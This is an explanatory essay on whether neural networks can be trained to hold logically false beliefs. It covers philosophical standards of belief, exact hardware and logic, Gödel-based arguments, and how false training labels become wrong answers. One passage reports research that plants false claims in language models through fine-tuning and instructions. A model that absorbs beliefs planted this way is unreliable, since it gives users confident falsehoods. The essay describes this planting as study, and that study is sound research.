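# Can a neural network be trained to hold logically false beliefs, and what would that show about machine reasoning?

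## What would count as a logically false belief in a neural network?

A logically false belief is one that could not be true however the world had turned out, such as the belief that two and two make five. People come to hold such beliefs through bad teaching or carelessness, and most give them up once someone points out the mistake. Neural networks, the systems behind today's chatbots, also produce wrong sums and bad arguments. It is harder to say whether a network can believe them, because it is unclear what would count as belief in a network.

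### Networks, training and language models

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs other numbers. It is made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed operation, such as replacing a negative total with zero. It then passes the result to other units. What the network computes depends on its weights, and a large network has billions of them, so nobody sets them by hand.

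Training sets a neural network's weights. For example, a small network meant to add single digits receives "2 + 2" in numerical form and gives each possible answer a score. The weights start out random, so the scores are useless at first. The training program compares the scores with the answer in its list of examples, then changes each weight slightly in whichever direction would have raised the listed answer's score. After many thousands of rounds, the network usually gives the listed answers, and often it also gets sums right that were never on the list. The training objective is the quantity that this process pushes up or down, which here is the gap between the scores and the listed answer. If the list gives 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, the program adjusts the weights towards 5 in the same way.

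A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate how it works with the phrase "New Orleans is in". A program splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so the numbers for "Orleans" come to reflect the "New" before it. The layer then transforms each list further with a plain neural network. The model uses the final list for the last token to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

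Training a language model usually takes two stages. In pre-training, a program gives the model the beginning of a passage and adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further to answer questions, often by having people rate several answers to the same prompt and making answers like the higher-rated ones more probable. Neither stage trains the model for truth, except to the extent that people tend to write true things and raters tend to prefer them.

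### Four kinds of falsehood

Suppose that a language model accepts each of the following:

- The capital of Australia is Sydney.
- 2 + 2 = 5.
- Canberra is the capital of Australia, and Canberra is not the capital of Australia.
- If it has rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. Therefore it has rained.

The claim that Sydney is Australia's capital is factually false. The capital is Canberra, but the claim would have been true if Australia had chosen Sydney. One has to look up the capital to discover the error, because nobody could find it by thinking about the sentence alone.

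The sum 2 + 2 = 5 is false because of what the numerals and the plus sign mean. 2 is 1 + 1, 3 is 2 + 1, 4 is 3 + 1 and 5 is 4 + 1. Adding 2 is adding 1 twice, so 2 + 2 = (2 + 1) + 1 = 3 + 1 = 4. And 4 is not 5, because if they were equal, subtracting 4 from each would give 0 = 1. This derivation doesn't depend on geography or physics, so no change in either could make it wrong. If someone put two apples in a bag, added two more and then counted five, the sensible conclusion would be that a fifth apple had got in somehow. One could decide to write "5" for the number four. The string "2 + 2 = 5" would then be true, but it would mean what "2 + 2 = 4" means now. Whether a network that outputs "2 + 2 = 5" might mean something else by its symbols is a separate question.

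A contradiction fails for an even simpler reason. "Not-P" is true exactly when P is false, so P and not-P are never both true, but one of them always is. A model that accepts both sentences about Canberra is therefore right about one of them, and its mistake is accepting them together. One can detect this mistake without knowing anything about Australia. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other, so a system that confidently rejects both has made a mistake.

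The argument about the wet street infers P from "if P then Q" and "Q", an invalid rule of inference called affirming the consequent. Rules are valid or invalid rather than true or false, because they are not statements. A rule is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false. Modus ponens, which infers Q from "if P then Q" and "P", is valid. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, illustrates this with nonsense words: if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. A burst water main shows that affirming the consequent is invalid, since the street is wet and rain would have made it wet, but no rain has fallen. One possible counterexample is enough to make a rule invalid, and the burst main remains possible even on days when it has rained. The rule therefore cannot be valid in some circumstances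 and invalid in others.

Anyone who applied the rule without exception would also end up with contradictions. Let Q be "either it is raining or it is not", which is always true. On the standard logical reading of "if", the sentence "if the Moon is made of cheese, then Q" is also true, and applying the rule to it gives the conclusion that the Moon is made of cheese. The sentence "if the Moon is not made of cheese, then Q" is true as well, and applying the rule to it gives the opposite conclusion. People who commit this fallacy apply the rule more selectively, and a network might too. That makes a bad rule harder to detect than a bad sum, since many of its conclusions are true, as when someone infers rain from wet streets. Detecting the rule in a network requires a series of cases in which Q is true and P is false.

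### When does printing a sentence amount to believing it?

If a language model prints "5" when a user types "2 + 2 =", there are three standards for deciding whether it believes that 2 + 2 = 5.

Under the most lenient standard, a network believes whatever sentences it outputs. A model trained to write "2 + 2 = 5" meets this standard, but so does a model continuing a passage from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where "5" may be an excellent prediction of the next token. A model also meets it when a user has asked it to play a hopeless pupil, or when sampling happens to draw an improbable token. In these last three cases, the output gives no reason to expect the model to make arithmetic errors in other tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet.

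A reliance standard is more demanding because it requires the network to use the claim in other tasks and maintain it when challenged. To test a model that answers 5 to "2 + 2", one could ask how much change is due from ten dollars after buying two coffees at two dollars each, have it write a program that marks children's homework, or ask it to find the mistakes in a worksheet that includes "2 + 2 = 5". One could also tell it that its training was faulty and ask it to work out the sum from first principles. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran tests like these on language models after getting them to accept false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). They asked the models for smart-oven code and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The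 case for belief is much stronger if a model also gives five dollars as the change for the coffees than if it gets only the bare sum wrong, which would show just an odd response to one string of symbols.

In the cake example, we can work out what a consistent believer would say about bakeries because we can imagine a world with hotter ovens. We can't imagine a world where 2 + 2 = 5. Suppose the model also holds, correctly, that 3 + 2 = 5. Then 5 − 2 should equal both 2 and 3. Changing 3 + 2 as well would remove this contradiction but force further changes, until it was doubtful that "+" still meant addition. A network can therefore rely on a wrong sum in many of its answers, but hardly in all of them.

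Under an internal standard, a network believes a claim if its internal activity represents the claim as true, regardless of how the network behaves. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. For the model that prints 5, they could train a probe on sums such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 + 4 = 9, then check how it classifies 2 + 2 = 5. If the probe classifies it as false, the model is printing a sentence that it represents internally as false, and is better described as play-acting than as believing.

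Different tests of belief can give conflicting results for the same model. Slocum and colleagues trained one model to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text containing the law, it correctly identified it as an error. They also put false claims in models' instructions without training the models on them. These models used most of the claims in their work and even appeared to believe them when tested with an ordinary probe, but often abandoned them in an argument. Results like these suggest that language models have belief-like tendencies more than definite beliefs. Language models, like people to some extent, answer differently depending on the kind of question, and there may be no single entry that settles what they "really" think.

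### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

The reliance standard has a philosophical precedent in Dennett's (1981) *True Believers*. People predict one another by treating the other person as a rational agent, working out what that person ought to believe and want in his or her situation, and expecting action to match. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. It also works on chess computers. One can predict that the machine will not take a knight by assuming it knows that it would lose a rook by doing so. Dennett argues that a system believes P if P is among the beliefs in the interpretation that best predicts what the system does, and that there is nothing more to believing P than this. A lectern has no beliefs on this account, because saying that it wants to stay where it is and believes that it is there predicts nothing that one did not already know.

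On this account, even a thermostat has a few beliefs, though they have very little content. Dennett notes that the same device, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank, so little ties its states to temperature in particular. The same worry applies to a tiny network that only maps pairs of symbols to a third symbol. The states of a chatbot that also calculates change, writes programs and explains long division are tied to numbers in many more ways.

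Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argues that this does not make belief subjective. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which nobody can find by cutting an object open but which are real enough to use in calculations. His test for a real pattern comes from information theory. Sending a picture made of 900 black and white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If a shorter message will do, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, with these exceptions", the picture has a pattern, whether or not anyone has noticed it.

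The same test applies to arithmetic. Suppose a network answers ten thousand sums. If the rule "correct, except that it adds one whenever both numbers are even" reproduces nearly all its answers, the network has a real pattern of error, which is a large part of what we need to say it holds a false belief. If its wrong answers can only be listed one at a time, the errors are noise.

Logical falsehoods are nonetheless awkward for Dennett, because his interpreter starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, with no contradictory beliefs, and revises that assumption only as the evidence requires. When a person does seem to hold contradictory beliefs, Dennett thinks there may be no fact of the matter about which beliefs the person has. Plainly absurd beliefs also trouble him. He describes a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to settle a bet on whether rabbits are birds, and says it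 would take "a bit of a story" to accept that the man really believed rabbits were birds. Developers can often supply such a story for a network, since they can inspect its training data. Training on a million wrong sums would explain a false belief about addition rather well, but would do less to make sense of a contradiction.

### The case for looking inside

Some philosophers think belief requires more than a pattern in behaviour. Jerry Fodor, as Dennett describes him, held that beliefs are real only if the pattern also exists as structures in the brain. Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar demand of language models, on practical grounds. They accept that many accounts of belief need no internal representation, but they think behaviour alone is poor evidence of belief in a language model.

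One of their reasons concerns betting. To learn how confident a person is in a claim, one can ask for a probability x and pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim proves true and 1 − x² dollars if it proves false. Someone whose real confidence is p then expects to receive p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²) dollars. This amount is largest when x equals p, so an honest answer earns the most on average. A language model cannot collect the money and may have no use for it. But researchers can read and change any number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain.

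Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree. Accuracy means that it mostly marks truths as true, on subjects where the model can be expected to get them right. Coherence means that it is logically consistent and does not change when a sentence is reworded. Uniformity means that it encodes truth the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Use means that the model draws on it to produce output. They illustrate use with a shopper choosing between a $50 record player and a similar one at $75. If a researcher shifts the model's internal activity for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the $75 player because it is cheaper, the model was relying on that representation.

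They require all four because any one alone is easy to satisfy by accident. In earlier work, they took probes that scored above 80% on common facts and tested them on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, which showed that the probes had not been tracking truth.

Applied strictly, the accuracy and coherence requirements would make it hard for a network to be badly wrong about logic and still have beliefs. The more wrong sums it accepts, the less accurate its representations are, and a contradiction is incoherent by definition. Herrmann and Levinstein do leave room for error. They start with claims that the model surely gets right, use these to find the representation, and then use the representation to look for mistakes elsewhere. This should work for a large language model with one false sum planted in it, but not for a small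 network trained only on wrong sums. For models trained on specially made data, they suggest asking whether the beliefs are reasonable given the evidence. By that standard, it would be reasonable for a network to believe that 2 + 2 = 5 if all its training examples had 2 + 2 = 5.

### The case against talking of belief

Shanahan doubts that the word "belief" applies to neural networks, at least simple ones. A language model that hasn't been built into a chatbot only estimates which words are likely to follow which. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. He points out that one can also know that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", though the phrase states no fact. Because the model can't check its words against anything outside them, he doesn't think it has beliefs in the full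 sense.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that this means language models cannot have beliefs, as many readers took it to. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is apt. He thinks it applies most naturally when somebody walks over to a pot, looks to see whether it is full of water and reports back. A text-only chatbot cannot do that. Less caution is needed as a system gains the ability to take in images, fetch web pages, run programs or steer a robot, and assistants in ordinary use now do the first three.

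Herrmann and Levinstein object that the argument from next-word prediction confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) likewise allows that a next-word predictor could in principle be a user of meaning. This seems right, but it shows only that a model might track truth and leaves open whether any given model does.

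The objection that a model lacks contact with the world is weakest in logic and arithmetic. Shanahan says that formal reasoning is content-neutral, so a model's isolation from the world is no reason to deny that it reasons. Arithmetic looks similar, since a system can check 2 + 2 by counting four marks in its own text. Shanahan's worry about logic is instead that a model may produce arguments by completing patterns from human writing, with no guarantee that each step preserves truth.

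From here on, "belief" means a stable disposition to treat a statement as true across different questions, tasks and challenges. This is the reliance standard, which is close to Dennett's. The output standard would count every quotation and piece of play-acting as a belief. The internal standard depends too heavily on probes, which can detect something that merely correlates with truth in the test sentences. Internal evidence still matters, mainly because a model told to pretend can pass many behavioural tests. Belief in this sense is a matter of degree and does not imply consciousness.

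A model that accepts P in one wording and rejects it in another has no stable disposition toward P, so it lacks a belief about P. We could therefore hope to find contradictory beliefs only where the conflict takes a few steps of reasoning to reach and the model has never put the two beliefs together. Evidence of belief in an invalid rule would be a network that draws the bad conclusion across many subjects and keeps defending the step after someone mentions the burst water main as a counterexample.

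## Does running on exact hardware bind a network to logic?

A computer chip consists of circuits that perform logical operations. An AND circuit, for example, outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Billions of these circuits together add, multiply and compare numbers, and they hardly ever go wrong. A neural network is a program running on a chip, so these circuits carry out everything it does. This can make it seem that a network couldn't be illogical unless the chip broke, because chips don't get tired or careless as people do.

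This description of the chip is nearly right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. "Logical" means different things for circuits and for beliefs. A circuit is logical in that it gives the output its design specifies for each input. A set of beliefs is logical if it is consistent, and an argument is logical if its conclusion follows from its premises. A circuit can work perfectly whether or not the sentence it encodes is true, so a word processor displays "2 + 2 = 5" as reliably as "2 + 2 = 4".

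Unlike a word processor, which only stores what a person typed, a network computes its own answers. It can still compute a false answer by correct steps, as a single unit can show.

### Wrong sums from correct arithmetic

Take a network with one unit, which computes y = w1·a + w2·b + c. Here a and b are the numbers to add, w1 and w2 are weights, and c is a constant that training also adjusts. Suppose that every total in the training examples is one too high:

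- 0 + 0 → 1
- 1 + 0 → 2
- 0 + 1 → 2
- 3 + 4 → 8

In the sum 0 + 0, both products are zero, so c must be 1. The sum 1 + 0 then requires w1 + 1 = 2, so w1 = 1, and 0 + 1 requires w2 = 1 in the same way. These values also fit the last example, since 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. When the trained unit receives 2 and 2, it computes 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 5. Each multiplication and addition is correct, but the unit is computing a + b + 1 when the right answer is a + b. It will also give 351 for 100 + 250, although neither number appeared in the examples.

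The arithmetic of training is just as exact. Suppose the unit starts as a perfect adder, with both weights at 1 and c at 0, and the next example is 2 + 2 → 5. The unit outputs 4, and the training program correctly calculates that this is 1 below the listed answer. It multiplies this shortfall by a small step size, say 0.01, and adds the result to c. It also multiplies that result by each weight's input and adds the product to the weight. The weights become 1.02, c becomes 0.01 and the output for 2 + 2 rises to 4.09. Over many examples, the weights settle back to 1 while c climbs to 1. On a less accurate computer, the unit would probably learn the false rule less precisely.

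Real hardware isn't exact, because it stores most numbers with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. In a 16-bit format often used for neural networks, 2,048 + 1 comes out as 2,048 because the format cannot store 2,049. Rounding was already a concern in 1947, when the mathematician Alan Turing described a planned computer to the London Mathematical Society (*Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*). Turing said that people who calculate by hand can use common sense to judge how accurate their answers are, but users of the machine would need mathematically proved limits on the error.

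Rounding can change a network's answer when two answers have almost equal scores, but it does not cause the answer 5 here. The trained unit uses only small whole numbers, which a computer stores exactly, so unlimited precision would not change its output. Chips also round as their designs specify. A defender of the argument from hardware could therefore admit that computer arithmetic is approximate and still correctly insist that the circuits are faultless, but the unit would output 5 even on faultless circuits.

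### One unit, two rules of inference

The same thing can happen with rules of inference. A threshold unit fires, meaning it outputs 1, if the sum of its weighted inputs exceeds a set threshold. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 1.5. One input is 1 when "if P then Q" is true, and the other is 1 when Q is true. Whenever the unit fires, the system it belongs to concludes P.

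This unit implements the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose P is "it has rained" and Q is "the street is wet". Each can be true or false, which gives four possible cases. On the standard logical reading, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

| Has it rained? (P) | Is the street wet? (Q) | Is "if P then Q" true? | Total input | Does the unit conclude that it has rained? |
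|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes, correctly |
| Yes | No | No | 0 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes, wrongly |
| No | No | Yes | 1 | No |

On the day of the burst water main, both inputs are 1. Their total is 2, which is more than 1.5, so the unit fires as it should, and the system wrongly concludes that it has rained.

If the second input is connected to P instead of Q, and the system concludes Q when the unit fires, the unit performs modus ponens, which is valid. Its weights and threshold are the same as before, but it now fires only when P and "if P then Q" are both true. An engineer would call the unit an AND gate in both arrangements. Checking its arithmetic would not show whether it was reasoning well or badly, because that depends on what its inputs and output stand for in the rest of the system.

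### Two kinds of machine error

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing discussed the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He had proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine programmed for this game, he wrote, would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic so that its accuracy did not give it away. Such a machine would output wrong answers without believing them, as a chatbot does when it plays a weak student.

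Turing thought the claim that machines can't make mistakes confused "errors of functioning" with "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which by definition have no such faults and so can't make mistakes in this sense. An error of conclusion happens when a machine outputs a false statement, which is possible only if its output has a meaning. A machine with no faults can still make this kind of error. Turing's example is a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1".

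He also gave what he called a less perverse example, a machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases, and he expected its method to give wrong results occasionally. Elsewhere in the paper he illustrated the danger with English children, most of whom decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French, because they have sampled too little of the world. The adding unit has a worse problem, since its examples are false, but it generalises from them in much the same way. Any network that learns from examples is a machine of this kind, so functioning perfectly does not guarantee that its conclusions will be true.

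Douglas Hofstadter made a similar argument in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on logic and minds. He held that people who think computers must be logical in everything they do are confusing two levels, the machine's operations and the statements it produces. A computer instructed to print illogical statements makes a mistake only if it prints something else. He argued that reliable parts don't guarantee reliable thoughts in brains either. A neuron reliably fires when its incoming signals add up to more than its threshold, yet people hold all sorts of false and irrational beliefs and make mistakes in arithmetic.

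Even if real neurons are noisier than this, noise is an unlikely explanation for affirming the consequent, since many people make that mistake in the same direction and can give reasons for it. Their brains are probably working normally and carrying out a bad inference.

### Networks can represent false tables as well as true ones

The threshold unit comes from a theory of the brain that tied neural networks closely to logic. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) assumed that a neuron either fires or does not. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs have just fired and none of its inhibitory inputs has. Each firing then corresponds to the proposition that those conditions held a moment earlier.

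McCulloch and Pitts proved that formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", with allowance for the time signals take to travel, can describe any net without loops. They also proved that for nearly any such formula, one can build a net that behaves as the formula describes. The exceptions are formulas that are true when all their inputs are false, because a neuron in their theory needs some input to fire. Adding a neuron that always fires removes this restriction. They concluded that the fundamental relations in psychology are those of two-valued logic, in which every proposition is either true or false.

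The theorems describe which patterns of firing a net can produce, and these include patterns that encode falsehoods as well as truths. The theorems therefore don't prove that brains and networks must think logically.

For example, a network for adding two single digits could have ten input lines for each digit, with only the line for that digit's value on. Each of the 100 possible sums has a threshold unit connected to the two matching lines, so the unit for 2 + 2 fires only when both digits are 2. Each threshold unit connects to one of 19 output units, labelled 0 to 18, and an output unit fires if any unit connected to it fires. The output unit for 4 has five connections, from 0 + 4, 1 + 3, 2 + 2, 3 + 1 and 4 + 0. If we move the 2 + 2 unit's connection from output 4 to output 5, the network answers 5 to 2 + 2 and gets the other 99 sums right.

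We could move any of the other connections as well. Since each of the 100 sums can have any of 19 answers, networks of this design can represent 19¹⁰⁰ different addition tables, or about 10¹²⁸, of which only one is correct. The same construction works for any finite table of questions and answers, including one that infers P from "if P then Q" and Q. Training won't necessarily find every table that a network can represent, but the mathematics of what networks can compute doesn't rule out the false ones.

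McCulloch and Pitts gave an example of a net that misreports the world. If a cold object touches the skin very briefly, people feel heat. To account for this, they designed a net in which the neuron for the sensation of heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. A brief touch of cold meets the second condition, so the net falsely signals heat while following its formula exactly. They remarked that how well perception corresponds to the outside world depends on the net's structure, and that altering the net can cause hallucinations and delusions.

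### What a theorem prover guarantees

Some programs are bound to logic in a stronger sense. A theorem prover starts with statements called axioms and derives further statements from them using rules of inference. If all its rules are valid and the program has no bugs, it cannot affirm the consequent, because no rule allows that step. The prover's rules apply to the statements it outputs, while a neural network's fixed rules apply to its weights and activity. The network's answers about rain or arithmetic depend on the values of those weights.

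Even so, a prover's valid rules guarantee that its theorems are true only if its axioms are true. If someone adds 2 + 2 = 5 to the usual axioms of arithmetic, which already yield 2 + 2 = 4, the prover can reach a contradiction without an invalid step. Standard logic then allows it to derive any statement. A proof checker attached to a language model gives the same conditional guarantee for the proofs it passes, but it doesn't change what the model itself accepts.

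Checking the axioms for contradictions would not be enough either, because a consistent system can still contain a false axiom. An example comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who argued that machines are bound by logic in a way that human minds are not.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

*Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas, 1961) bases its argument on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms and rules that can express simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a formula that in effect means "this formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the formula, the formula would be false, and Gödel showed that a consistent system cannot prove a false formula of this kind. So the system doesn't prove the formula, which is therefore true.

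Suppose we add the denial of this formula as a new axiom. The new system is still consistent, since the old one could not prove the formula. But the formula is true, so the new axiom is false. Lucas described such a system as "not actually inconsistent, but rather wrong". A theorem prover using it would assert a falsehood from the start without ever contradicting itself.

Lucas mainly argued that no machine is a complete model of the mind. He held that any machine is a physical version of a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a Gödel formula that it cannot produce as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true. A second machine could include the formula among its axioms, but it would have a Gödel formula of its own.

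*Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, quotes a summary of a related argument that the physicist Roger Penrose defended. Suppose a formal system F captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound, and that it remains sound when we add the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel formula of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system cannot prove that formula, so F does not capture all my reasoning.

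Both men were arguing that minds are not machines. Whether or not they were right about minds, their picture of machines is relevant here because it resembles the idea that exact hardware makes a network logical. Lucas allowed his machine to make random choices, such as which theorem to prove, but only among steps that could not lead to inconsistency. It was not allowed to "prove" something false or use an invalid method. His machine is bound to logic because he stipulated that it would be, and no such stipulation applies to a trained network.

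The argument doesn't apply to an inconsistent machine, because under standard logic an inconsistent system proves every formula, including its own Gödel formula. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this objection with Lucas before Lucas's paper appeared. We also can't safely assume that a system like ourselves is consistent, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

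Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". People usually drop a contradiction once they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would affirm both halves and could then affirm anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the machine couldn't necessarily affirm anything if it used a logic that stops contradictions from spreading, or if the inconsistency were too well hidden to be used. The philosopher Stanisław Krajewski claims to have proved that every version of the argument ends in a vicious circle, in inconsistency or in accepting a false statement.

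For neural networks, the problem arises earlier, in the step from a machine to a formal system. One could write out a network's weights, its input and every multiplication as a valid proof. For the adding unit, it would prove that weights of 1 and 1, a constant of 1 and inputs of 2 and 2 give an output of 5. That is true of the unit, and 2 + 2 = 5 does not appear in the proof. One could also treat all the arithmetical statements that a large language model accepts as a theory. That theory might be false or inconsistent however exact the hardware is, but Lucas's argument requires it to be consistent.

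Turing answered an argument much like Lucas's in the 1947 lecture, fourteen years before Lucas published his. For some logical systems, no machine can sort all the provable formulas from the unprovable ones with certainty, so a machine built to do this must sometimes give no answer. According to the argument, a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and eventually reach an answer. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. Mathematicians make mistakes when they try new techniques, and others give them another chance. A machine could likewise give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems do not establish how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not claimed to be infallible.

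Turing explained in 1950 that there are yes-or-no questions about what other machines will do that even an ideal computer with unlimited memory must either answer wrongly or never answer. A machine that always answers must therefore get some wrong, even if its hardware never fails.

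## How do wrong examples in the training data become wrong answers?

Training determines which of many possible addition tables a network learns, but training data are rarely consistent on every sum. A language model's training text might give the answer to 2 + 2 as 4 in thousands of schoolbooks, 5 in essays about Orwell, and 3 or 22 in mistakes or jokes. The model's answer then depends on how common the wrong answers are and whether they match one another.

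### What the training objective rewards

Pre-training penalises a language model for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. The penalty, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

Suppose that 4 follows "2 + 2 =" in 60% of the training passages and 5 follows it in the other 40%, and that nothing else in a passage indicates which answer is coming. If the model gives 4 a probability of p and gives 5 the rest, its average loss is:

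−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

Raising p lowers the loss on the 4s and raises it on the 5s. The two effects balance where 0.6/p = 0.4/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.6 and an average loss of about 0.67. A model that gave 4 a probability of 99% would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be about 1.85, because its loss on each 5 would be 4.6. Training would therefore lower that probability to 60%.

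Nothing in this formula refers to arithmetic. If the 4s and 5s changed places, the same calculation would give 5 a probability of 0.6.

The printed answer also depends on how a program picks tokens from these probabilities. If the program draws tokens in proportion to their probability, it prints 5 in 40% of runs, and the model has no stable disposition to treat either answer as true. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, it prints 4 every time. With greedy decoding, raising the share of 5s in the training text from 49% to 51% would change the printed answer from always 4 to always 5, although the probabilities would hardly move.

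It matters a lot that nothing else in the passage indicates the answer. If the same number of false sums all came from essays about Orwell, the model could learn to predict 5 in those essays and 4 everywhere else, with a loss close to zero in both cases.

### Errors that scatter and errors that agree

Now suppose that only 40% of the passages give 4, and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong answers, at 6% each. The loss is again lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. Random draws would then give a wrong answer 60% of the time, but greedy decoding would always give 4, because it is the most likely single answer. If all the wrong passages had given 5 instead, greedy decoding would always give 5, even though the number of false statements is the same.

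The same thing happens across different sums, because a network uses the same weights for many of them. The single adding unit learned a + b + 1 because the corrections pushed its constant upwards overall. If the totals had been split at random, half one too high and half one too low, the corrections would mostly have cancelled out and the unit would have stayed close to correct addition.

A random error is a wrong answer that one cannot predict from the problem, while a coherent error comes from applying one false rule consistently. The calculation suggests that a network should tolerate many random errors but far fewer coherent ones.

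Early evidence for this tolerance came from image recognition. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled picture, they added 100 with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of every 101 labels were right, and each of the nine wrong digits had about 10. Although the right label was only slightly more common than each wrong one, their best network still recognised 91% of new digits. On a harder set of photographs, a network scored 85% with ten random labels for every clean one.

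They then kept 20 noisy labels for each clean one and raised the share of one particular wrong label until it was as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread errors until the two labels were almost equally common, as expected from the calculation. But noisier data required more correct examples. To reach 90% accuracy on the digits, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

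### Learning false answers by heart

A network can also memorise random errors. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in a set of photographs with a random one. Each picture kept the same label throughout training, so a network could learn the labels individually by seeing the set many times. Several networks learned 99% to 100% of them. On new pictures they scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten categories. On a larger set of over a million pictures in 1,000 categories, a network learned 95% of the random labels.

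The result surprised researchers. The standard view was that networks did well on new cases because they could fit only fairly simple patterns. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, a network limited in that way should have failed to fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples, where d is the number of values that describe each example.

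It would be an overstatement to say these networks believed their labels. Their errors are noise by Dennett's test, and what a network learned about one picture did not help it with the next.

A network trained on arithmetic can learn a rule and a list of exceptions together. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) showed this in *To grok or not to grok*, using addition on a clock with 97 hours, numbered 0 to 96, where 50 + 60 = 13 because the count starts again after 96. In a typical run, they trained a small network on half of the 9,409 possible sums and gave random answers to 35% of the training sums, making about 1,650 of them false. The network learned nearly all the training answers, including the false ones, and also correctly answered nearly all the sums it had never seen.

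Some units in the network had weights that rose and fell in a regular wave, and they carried out the general rule for addition. Others had irregular weights and stored the false answers. When Doshi and colleagues removed the irregular units one by one, the network lost the false answers but still added correctly. When they removed the regular units first, it kept the false answers but could no longer add new numbers.

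Enough weight decay also stopped the network from keeping the exceptions at all. Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the examples keep pushing it back up. Thousands of sums push up the weights for the general rule, but each exception needs weights of its own. With enough weight decay, the network scored 100% on new sums but about 65% on its training list, because it gave the true answers to the sums with false labels. With too many false answers or too few examples, however, the network memorised the whole list and could only guess at new sums.

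Liu and Lu (2026) went further in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, making up to 80% of the training answers false for addition on a clock with 113 hours. Even at 80%, correct addition fits 20% of the examples, while any rival rule of the form "the right answer plus k" fits fewer than 1%. The trained network often got new sums wrong. But when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights, the network added almost perfectly. This showed that it had learned the correct rule, but the exceptions it had memorised were interfering with its answers.

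Under the reliance standard, the unfiltered network doesn't believe the true sums, since it often gives other answers. Someone who favours the internal standard could reply that it knew how to add all along. Using the filter requires knowing the form of the correct solution, so it would be harder to apply to a network whose rule nobody had worked out. Liu and Lu also found that removing whole units helped much less than filtering, so the rule and the exceptions were more entangled than the earlier experiment suggests. Early in training, their networks learned the false answers slightly faster than the true ones, which counts against the idea that networks learn the truth first and the errors later.

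### Right and wrong solutions to the same problem

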